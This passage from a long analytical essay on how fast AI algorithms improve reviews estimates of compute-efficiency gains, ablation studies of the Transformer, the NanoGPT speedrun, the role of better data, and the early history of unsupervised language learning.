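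k is estimated from only 12 models, so the result is not robust. The estimate is 5× a year using the first generation of Llama, 4× using the second and 20× using Llama 3.1. Extra compute appeared to help less in Llama 3.1, so the formula attributes more of the overall improvement to b. Across the three generations, the intervals run from 1× to 50× a year. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

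The highest prominent estimate comes from a post by Aaron Scher of MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. For every fifth point on an index that averages ten tests, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with record-low training compute. The weighted average of the slopes was 57× a year for 2023 to 2025, and the median was 16×.

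Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has achieved it. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is possible and can use the earlier model's outputs as training data. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. The *Rosetta Stone* paper's estimate of algorithmic progress excludes models known to be distilled, while Scher included them because companies trying to catch up will use any help available.

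The individual lines in Scher's analysis ranged from about 2× a year at one level to 30,000× at another, and some had only two or three models on them. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how such estimates can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, it would reach 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Much of the saving probably reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

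A commenter on Scher's post argued that a few models with unusually inefficient training, such as Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and still got 44× for the weighted average and 16× for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. They disagreed more about the method than about the future. Scher expected the compute needed to match one leading efficient model to fall 20-fold over the following year, while the commenter expected about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up was also 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200×.

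Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also covered a separate statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40×. Ho's own best guess was about 10× a year once all training is counted, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50×, and he said these numbers might change from day to day. A rate of 10× a year would produce a million-fold gain over six years. Ho found this hard to reconcile with the similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart, and suspected that much of the gain comes from better data.

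| Estimate | What it follows | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a given image-recognition accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4 to 8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 1.5 to 64× (90%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a given score, 2024 to 2025 | 3.2× | 1.5 to 6.8× (90%) |
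| *Rosetta Stone* | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 1 to 50× |
| Scher | Training compute to catch up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 57× | 2 to 200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training compute for a given capability | 10× | 2 to 50× (80%) |

The higher estimates mostly use recent models and test scores, and the lower ones use older models or a narrower measure such as loss. Progress may have sped up, or test scores may reflect gains that loss does not. The published figures are not enough to settle this, because no single method covers the whole period.

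### Objections to the estimates

Parker Whitfill made the most serious statistical criticism of the 2024 study in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Whitfill argued that some developers have better algorithms than others at any given date, although the formula assumes they are all equally good, and that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

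Suppose the developer with the best algorithms can already beat its rivals with a modest dataset, so it doesn't pay for more data, while a weaker rival makes up for poor algorithms with a huge dataset. Their models perform about equally well. A researcher who cannot see that their algorithms differ will conclude that extra data hardly helps. Because datasets grew over the years as models improved, the researcher will then attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimate will be too low.

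Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the algorithms stay the same, researchers have put β at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. The rate of progress in their formula is h divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for that would turn a halving time of eight months into one of six years. Algorithms would then improve more slowly than both chips and the rate Hernandez and Brown proposed as a sign of a slowdown.

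Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. When better algorithms tended to go with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), the standard method gave 93% a year. When they tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), it gave 16.5%. These figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but they show that the bias could be large in either direction. Ho later described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

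Other evidence makes a ninefold error less likely. The *Rosetta Stone* paper avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within groups of models that share the same algorithms, and it finds a higher rate. Epoch AI also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model did much better on a broad test of knowledge, a gain equivalent to algorithmic progress of 2 to 5× a year. But it may have learned partly from a larger model, in which case the comparison would overstate algorithmic progress.

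The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also leaves out the benefits of post-training, in which developers train a model further after pretraining, for example on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's review, individual post-training techniques have usually improved results by the same amount as 5 to 30 times more training compute, and the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

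Later estimates that use test scores include some of these benefits but usually leave out the compute used for post-training, which developers rarely publish. This omission makes progress look faster than it is. Scher believed the missing compute was less than 10% of pretraining compute for most of the models in the analysis, but Grok 4 was a clear exception. Estimates that count only training compute also leave out the compute used to answer questions, and reasoning models use much more of it per question. A model that needs less compute for training but more for each answer may not use less overall.

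Developers also tune their models to the tests. A company that knows which tests customers and journalists will look at can train on similar questions, and some test questions end up in the training data by accident. Both are more likely to have affected newer models. Scher's index includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models score badly partly because their developers had other goals. Ho thought that correcting for tuning should lower the estimates only slightly, since models that do well on tests also tend to improve at other tasks, but he could not quantify the effect.

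### Not knowing the past rate and not being able to predict the next one

The wide intervals do not show that algorithmic progress is erratic, since a steady rate can also be poorly measured. Even an exact measurement would not guarantee that the rate stays the same the following year.

Farmer and Lafond's formula has a separate term for each of these problems. For algorithms, the error in the estimated rate is already very large. Over five years, the low end of Epoch AI's 80% interval gives a 32-fold gain, and the high end gives a gain of about 310 million-fold. By comparison, the 95% band for the cost of transistors ten years ahead spans a factor of 100.

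Better measurements could remove much of this uncertainty. Developers know how much compute they used and how well their models performed, but they keep most of this information private, with exceptions such as the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026. Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, so that developers' choices cannot distort the result. Such evidence would matter beyond product planning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. They did so in 49% of all simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest algorithmic progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress affected the outcome more than all the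 other inputs combined.

There is little evidence on whether the rate of progress is stable, and even a perfect measurement of the past would not settle the question. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, with faster progress afterwards. But they had too little data to detect smaller changes, and their method cannot give reliable rates for periods of a year or two. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, checked whether the benefit of extra compute had changed between periods since late 2022. Their estimates were slightly higher outside the baseline period, but no difference was statistically significant.

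The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates that the capability of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that came around the time developers began to build reasoning models. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have somewhat underestimated the next year's models. Compute was growing too, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms. The acceleration may also not be real, because when Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

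The rate could also slow if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or rise if growing investment and AI systems that help with research speed up the search. If a few improvements explain most of the past gains, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports, an average over ten years may predict the next two poorly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not claim that their rate would continue.

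The second premise is therefore unproven for the overall rate of progress. Nobody has a yearly record for algorithms comparable to the price records for chips, so nobody can yet say whether algorithms improve less regularly than chips.

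## Many small improvements or a few large ones

To predict algorithmic progress, a forecaster needs to know how many separate improvements produced past progress, as well as how fast it was. If it came from hundreds of small improvements, delays to a few would hardly matter, and next year's progress would probably resemble last year's. If two or three inventions produced most of it, the average rate would mainly reflect when those inventions happened to be made.

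### Problems with exact answers

Computer scientists have a long record of progress on problems they can define exactly, such as sorting a list. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces this record using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It groups the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem, and compares how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Suppose one way to sort a list of n items takes n² steps and another takes n × log₂ n. For a million items, the first takes a trillion steps and the second about 20 million, so the second is about 50,000 times faster on the same computer.

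Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These large gains typically came when the original method took exponentially many steps and a later one did not.

Progress within an algorithm family usually came in jumps. The obvious way to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure that lets a program find its most-used entries quickly, takes exponentially many steps. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps for n entries, and the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about n × log n. Fifty years later, nobody had found a faster exact algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast such "large, but infrequent improvements" with hardware, which improved smoothly.

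An average over families is therefore a poor guide to any one problem. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, but a company waiting for a faster solution to one problem would probably have seen no improvement for a long time and then, perhaps, a large jump. Between 1940 and 2019, researchers had about a 0.5% chance in any year of replacing an algorithm that takes about n² steps with one that takes about n. At that rate, the chance over 20 years is about 10%.

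Gains from better algorithms also tend to be larger on larger problems. The best algorithm for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, beats the original by a factor of 15 when searching 100 items and by about four million when searching 100 million. Across all algorithm families, 18% improved faster than hardware on problems with a thousand items, and 43% did so on problems with a billion.

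Sherry and Thompson considered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes language models. Their results are a reason to suspect that progress in language models is also uneven, and that new methods may help large models more than small ones.

### Taking a language model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team based mainly at MIT, looks for the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. The MIT team ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

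| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Training with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, instead of a simpler method (SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way of marking each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| A newer mathematical function inside the units | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | less than 1.05× |

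The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Four of the changes, all except AdamW, separate an early Transformer from the team's modern version. The product of their separate gains is 3.55×, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×. The team compares this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so a mechanic who judged by that test would overrate the modern engine.

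The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM, the design it replaced, was also smaller than its separate improvements would suggest. Those multiply to 21.7×, but the team measured a gain of 7.9× using curves fitted to many training runs, and 5.9× using individual runs. Published estimates for changes the team did not test, including better data, raise the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

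### Two changes that help large models more

The team found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison with models of different sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can compare each token directly with all earlier ones.

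The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The two designs follow scaling laws of the form L = E + a·C^(−b), where L is loss and C is compute, but the exponent b was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the second term therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

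The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even if nobody improves it further. This improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Later refinements to the Transformer seem to help about equally at every size, since the early version had almost the same exponent (0.089) as the refined one.

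The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a fixed amount of compute between making the model larger and training it on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model the DeepMind team trained.

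The MIT team derived a formula for how much compute this correction saves. It gives 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. The formula assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which nobody can confirm for many models. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it went uncorrected for so long because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs.

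The MIT team then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, it estimates a gain of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7× from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6× from everything else it counted. Together these make about 3,360×, which is within a factor of about 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. Measured this way, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Adding Chinchilla scaling, the other change whose gain depends on scale, brings the share to 88%.

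### How growing compute can look like steady invention

A single scale-dependent invention can produce what looks like years of steady algorithmic progress. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the old method's compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers adopt it in year 0 and never improve it, but they use ten times more compute every two years:

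| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Gain over the year-0 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 10× | 1× |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 20× | 1× |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 40× | 1× |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 80× | 1× |

A researcher who compares each new model with the old method will report that algorithms improve by 41% a year, even though nobody has invented a new algorithm since year 0. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example with its own estimates. A series of increasingly large models that all share one modern design improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers.

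If most algorithmic progress is of this kind, its apparent regularity comes from the growth of training compute. A forecaster could extend the trend for as long as compute keeps growing, which depends on investors continuing to pay for larger runs. Anyone who could not afford larger runs would have gained much less. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates a total gain of perhaps 20× between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.3× a year. By comparison, hardware that doubles in performance every two years gains 32× in a decade.

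### Doubts about the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimates extend the curves by a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Small errors in the exponents therefore have a large effect on the estimated total gain. The team recalculated it with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger and 25% smaller, holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The original estimate was 22,000×, and the recalculated values ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more robust than the estimate of the total.

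The LSTM might also do better than it did in these experiments. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but published little about scaling LSTMs, and a thorough search for better training settings could narrow the LSTM's gap with the Transformer. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD, the simpler training method in the ablation table, much worse than AdamW and related methods for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

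Still, other estimates also suggest that the Transformer was an unusually large step. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed a 60× gain to it, and Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20 to 50× at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The MIT team's curves give about 77× at 2017 compute levels. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also found a pronounced change in the pace of progress in 2017, and in no other year.

The MIT team may have missed another scale-dependent change. It counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of the network for each token, as a constant 2× gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites two studies that found larger gains. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. If these estimates are right, large runs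 benefited from three major changes instead of two, and progress depended on compute even more than the team calculated.

### Small steps in a public competition

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers better evidence for gradual accumulation because its records include the code for every step. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 graphics processors. In May 2024 this took about 45 minutes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that by April 2026 contestants had set 82 records and made training 33 times faster.

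In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how original their ideas were. Together, these records gave a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a software library or adapting a known technique, account for a speed-up of about 21-fold, and deeper ideas for a further factor of about 1.5. METR counted only one idea as a breakthrough, a training method called Muon, which developers have since used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

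Most of the early records applied techniques already published elsewhere. From January 2025, contestants increasingly had to invent their own. Training time fell by a further 57%, and no single record contributed more than 8%. METR estimated that each 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work. This estimate is very uncertain, but it barely changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

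Two prolific contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For a single record, one of them tinkered for about 20 hours before finding the first sign of a gain. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. No contestant could have predicted which idea would work or when, but their combined progress was fairly regular, as with Moore's law.

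But the pace varied. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by about 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A commenter on the post had thought the competition was already saturated.

In October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method gives the model hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This single idea produced an almost sixfold speedup, larger than that from all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined. Someone who had studied METR's data would have expected the next record to save a few per cent of the time, but this one saved 83%.

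The speedrun's starting model has 124 million parameters, and a trick that helps at that size may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger. N-gram hints, for example, may be less useful to a large model that has already learned most common phrases. The competition also began with a Transformer and never scaled it up, so its results could not include the gains that account for most of the MIT team's estimate.

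### How much came from better data

The MIT experiments and the speedrun both keep the source of the training text fixed, so neither can measure improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The essay compares two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers added large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and quiz questions that resemble the tasks in common tests. Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute to see which change matters more.

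Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran this experiment with published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on many combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0×, and switching recipes gave 3.7×. Here too the separate gains overstate the total. Their product is 44×, but Patel and Han report a gain of 1.57× a year from changing both at once, which is about 15× over the six years.

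This result does not contradict the MIT team's. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2's, which already used the Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest single gain in the MIT estimate. The MIT team left out improvements in data, so neither experiment shows how the Transformer and better data compare over the whole period.

The advantage of better data may also shrink as models grow. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so removing low-quality text helps it. A large model can learn from nearly all text, and strict filtering would leave it with so little that it would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study that found that not filtering at all works best when there is enough compute. Patel and Han add that improvements to model design saved compute, and that many also kept large training runs from failing or slowing drastically.

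Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and code that uses the hardware more fully for 2.5. The last kind of gain is limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed.

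If better data caused most of the improvement, which Epoch AI also thinks is possible, forecasting becomes easier in one respect, because a company can buy much of it. According to Millidge, two leading suppliers of labelled data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories. Paying experts to write more examples is closer to what Armstrong and Sotala called grind than to insight, and a manager can plan it. But the datasets Patel and Han tested are mostly different selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text indefinitely.

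### What this means for timing

If progress comes mainly from small steps and better data, a product team can treat it much like progress in chips. The team can assume the cost of a given level of performance will keep falling, even if it doesn't know which ideas will lower that cost. The speedrun supports this view for a task with a clear score and a method that already works, at least until someone like Brunborg finds a much larger gain.

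If progress depends on a few major inventions, past inventions are very little help in predicting when the next will come. The MIT team found two between 2012 and 2023. If they arrive at random with a constant average frequency, two in 11 years is statistically compatible with anything from one every 18 months to one every 45 years. An average annual rate calculated from the same period does not show this uncertainty.

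Forecasters can do better once an invention exists. The MIT team's scaling curves show how researchers can use small experiments to estimate, with wide error margins, how much a new design will gain from more compute. The method fails if the new design looks no better than the old one at small scale. Researchers might then abandon an important invention before they have enough compute to see its value.

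Growing compute may also make inventions easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. With the compute now available, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so somebody would surely notice. On this view, compute growth roughly indicates when a discovery becomes likely, but not what it will be.

According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Those figures combine the effects of compute, data and methods, so they can't show whether a few inventions or many small changes caused the later improvement. But they do show that a long period of little improvement is a poor reason to expect improvement to stay slow.

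The second premise is therefore right about the timing of major inventions. It holds less well for overall progress, which can be fairly regular when many people work on small improvements or when growing compute makes an old invention more useful.

### Whether automated researchers could outrun compute

The same disagreement affects predictions of how fast AI could improve if AI systems did the research themselves. The number of these AI researchers could grow quickly even though the supply of chips could not. If the most valuable improvements only work in large training runs, the added researchers would struggle to find or benefit from them without more chips. The MIT team's estimate of only 20× for small training runs supports this compute-bottleneck argument.

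Forethought points out that scale dependence could also imply the opposite. If each level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to what researchers could find at today's scale. They might have far more left to discover, even if compute stopped growing now.

Computing power was not the main constraint in the speedrun. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." More researchers would probably have helped, and several groups have tested whether AI agents can do the same work.

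Early results were poor. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, leading models struggled to reproduce 19 known records even with detailed hints. In its July 2026 study, METR asked six models to beat a record of 85.56 seconds, giving them 32 graphics processors and spending up to $10,000 on a run. When METR repeated the measurements, it found that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, but that Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

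METR estimates that a 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour, so people would have achieved the larger gain for less than $4,000. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the best agents' ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents spent most of their budget on experiments, which METR thought they ran inefficiently.

Newer models have done much better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI computing company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the competition devoted to optimisers, the part of the training method that updates the weights. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in less than nine days, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%. Matching a human record is easier than setting a new one, because people have already shown that the result is possible.

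Automated researchers may be particularly well suited to improving data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements came from trying different selections of text and checking how the resulting models performed. An AI system could run many such tests. It would still need some data that experiments on existing text can't supply, such as records of how people do particular jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of this kind would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

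Automated researchers would also have to decide how far to trust small experiments. Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from small models about how to divide compute between model size and data, and the mistake wasted a lot of compute only at larger scale. Checking for errors like this takes large training runs, and adding researchers does not make those runs cheaper.

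## Unsupervised learning: a problem nobody could state

The third premise holds that language understanding and unsupervised learning needed new algorithms, not just more computing power. In 2015, researchers did not even know what an unsupervised learning algorithm should achieve.

Sutskever explained the contrast with supervised learning to Beyer. In supervised learning, a researcher picks a network large enough that some setting of its weights would solve the problem, and trains it until it makes few errors on the labelled examples. With enough examples, the error rate on new cases will be close to the error rate in training. Training therefore reduces the error the researcher cares about, so the researcher has good reason to expect success before starting.

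Sutskever also argued that a suitable setting of the weights exists for vision and speech. Neurons are slow, yet people recognise an object in a fraction of a second, so the brain can take only a few steps in sequence. A network with 10 or 15 layers should therefore be able to do the same. The remaining work was to collect the data and train the network.

Sutskever knew of no such argument for unsupervised learning. A network can learn to fill in the missing half of a photograph, but few people need that. Researchers hoped the network would learn something more useful along the way, but had no theory showing that it would. "I can't even articulate what it is we want from unsupervised learning," he said. He was still convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses".

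### What would have counted as success

Sutskever did have a test for unsupervised learning, because he saw it as a means to some other end. For example, a computer could watch many unlabelled YouTube videos and then be trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects. The first stage has succeeded if the computer becomes more accurate than it could have been without the videos, which anyone can measure. Sutskever judged that nobody had achieved this yet, and that unsupervised learning made no profound difference in any important application.

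The test gave forecasters little help, because researchers could not tell from it which unlabelled task to train on, and a series of experiments showing almost no benefit left no trend to extend.

Yoshua Bengio, who headed the machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, described another test to Beyer in early 2016. Researchers show a machine many pictures of cars, then ask it to "dream" up a new one. If the result is plausible and not a copy, the machine has learned something about what makes a car a car. Machines could already do this, but the pictures were blurry. Bengio wanted machines that could imagine the result of turning into oncoming traffic without experiencing it. People could not label everything in the world for them. He thought the full goal might take decades.

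LeCun's goal, common sense learned from unlabelled data, was the most demanding. In the abstract of a 2016 lecture, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, he asked whether a machine could learn how the physical world works the way baby animals do, and called this the challenge for the next decade of AI research. The following year, in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Ride a New Wave*, he gave the example of babies learning without instruction that a hidden object still exists and that an unsupported object falls.

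A method could pass one of these tests and fail the others. A program might draw convincing pictures of cars without getting any better at recognising them, or learn to classify product reviews without learning anything about falling objects.

### What researchers had tried

Unsupervised learning helped start the deep learning revival. Around 2006, several groups, including Bengio's, found a way to train networks with many layers, after earlier attempts had failed. *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2018 Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, explains the procedure. The first layer learns to encode the input so that the network can reconstruct the input from the code, which makes the network an autoencoder. The second layer then learns to encode the output of the first, and so on. Finally, the researcher adds an output for the label and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples.

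In 2009, two graduate students used this kind of pretraining to slightly outperform the best existing system on a standard speech test. That seems to be a success by Sutskever's standard, but the success did not last. Much of the benefit came from giving the network a good starting point for supervised training. Researchers then found that units that replace negative numbers with zero made deep networks easy to train from a random start. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, used such units and learned from more than a million labelled images, without an unsupervised stage.

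Reconstruction also rewards a network for preserving everything in the input, whether or not it matters later. To reconstruct a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a network has to encode a lot of detail about the grass. At a conference in spring 2015, Sutskever told Memisevic that the way researchers had been pursuing unsupervised learning might be "completely misguided and wrong", and he questioned reconstruction in particular. Memisevic disagreed at the time, but told RE•WORK a year later that Sutskever might be right. Variational autoencoders, a newer kind of autoencoder, add random noise to the code to limit how much information it can hold. This forces the network to discard some of the input, but training still favors keeping whatever helps reconstruction most.

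Word vectors did better. When Bengio began working on language, programs predicted the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occurred. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10¹⁵ possible three-word sequences, so a program never sees most of them. In 2000, Bengio proposed a neural network that learns a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word as it learns to predict the next word. If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" end up with similar vectors, what the network learns about one also applies to the other. Many language systems came to depend on these vectors, which reduced the number of labelled examples the systems needed.

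But these vectors described words, and a word had the same vector in every sentence. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same vectors. In 2015, Kiros and colleagues tried to learn vectors for whole sentences by training a network on novels to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. Supervised models still beat theirs, even on tasks with only a few thousand labelled examples.

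Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, were aimed more at Bengio's test. One network generates images from random numbers while another learns to tell these images from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. LeCun called this the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. GANs were tricky to train but later produced very realistic images. They also learned some reusable features of images, but these did not replace training on labelled images for image recognition.

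A 2015 experiment came very close to the method that later succeeded. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, who like Sutskever worked at Google, trained a network on unlabelled text, in one version by predicting the next word, and then fine-tuned it on a labelled task. It did better than an identical network that started from random weights and set records on several text classification datasets. This technically passed Sutskever's test, but the success was small, limited to a few narrow tasks, and did not show how far the method could go.

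### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, by then all at OpenAI, asked in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) why sentence vectors had done so poorly. They suspected that the networks were too small and had been trained on text unsuited to the tasks, such as novels when the task involved reviews of household goods. They therefore trained a larger network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network was an LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, and it learned only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

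They then froze the network and used its internal values as the input to a simple classifier, which they trained on labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier labelled sentences as positive or negative with 91.8% accuracy, compared with the previous record of 90.2%, held by a combination of 30 models. Older systems had been trained on the full set of 6,920 labelled sentences. The classifier matched some of them with at most a few dozen labels and beat them all with a few hundred.

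When Radford and colleagues examined the classifier, they found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment, even though the network had been trained without sentiment labels. On a separate set of film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When they fixed the unit at a positive value, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a negative value, it generated mostly complaints.

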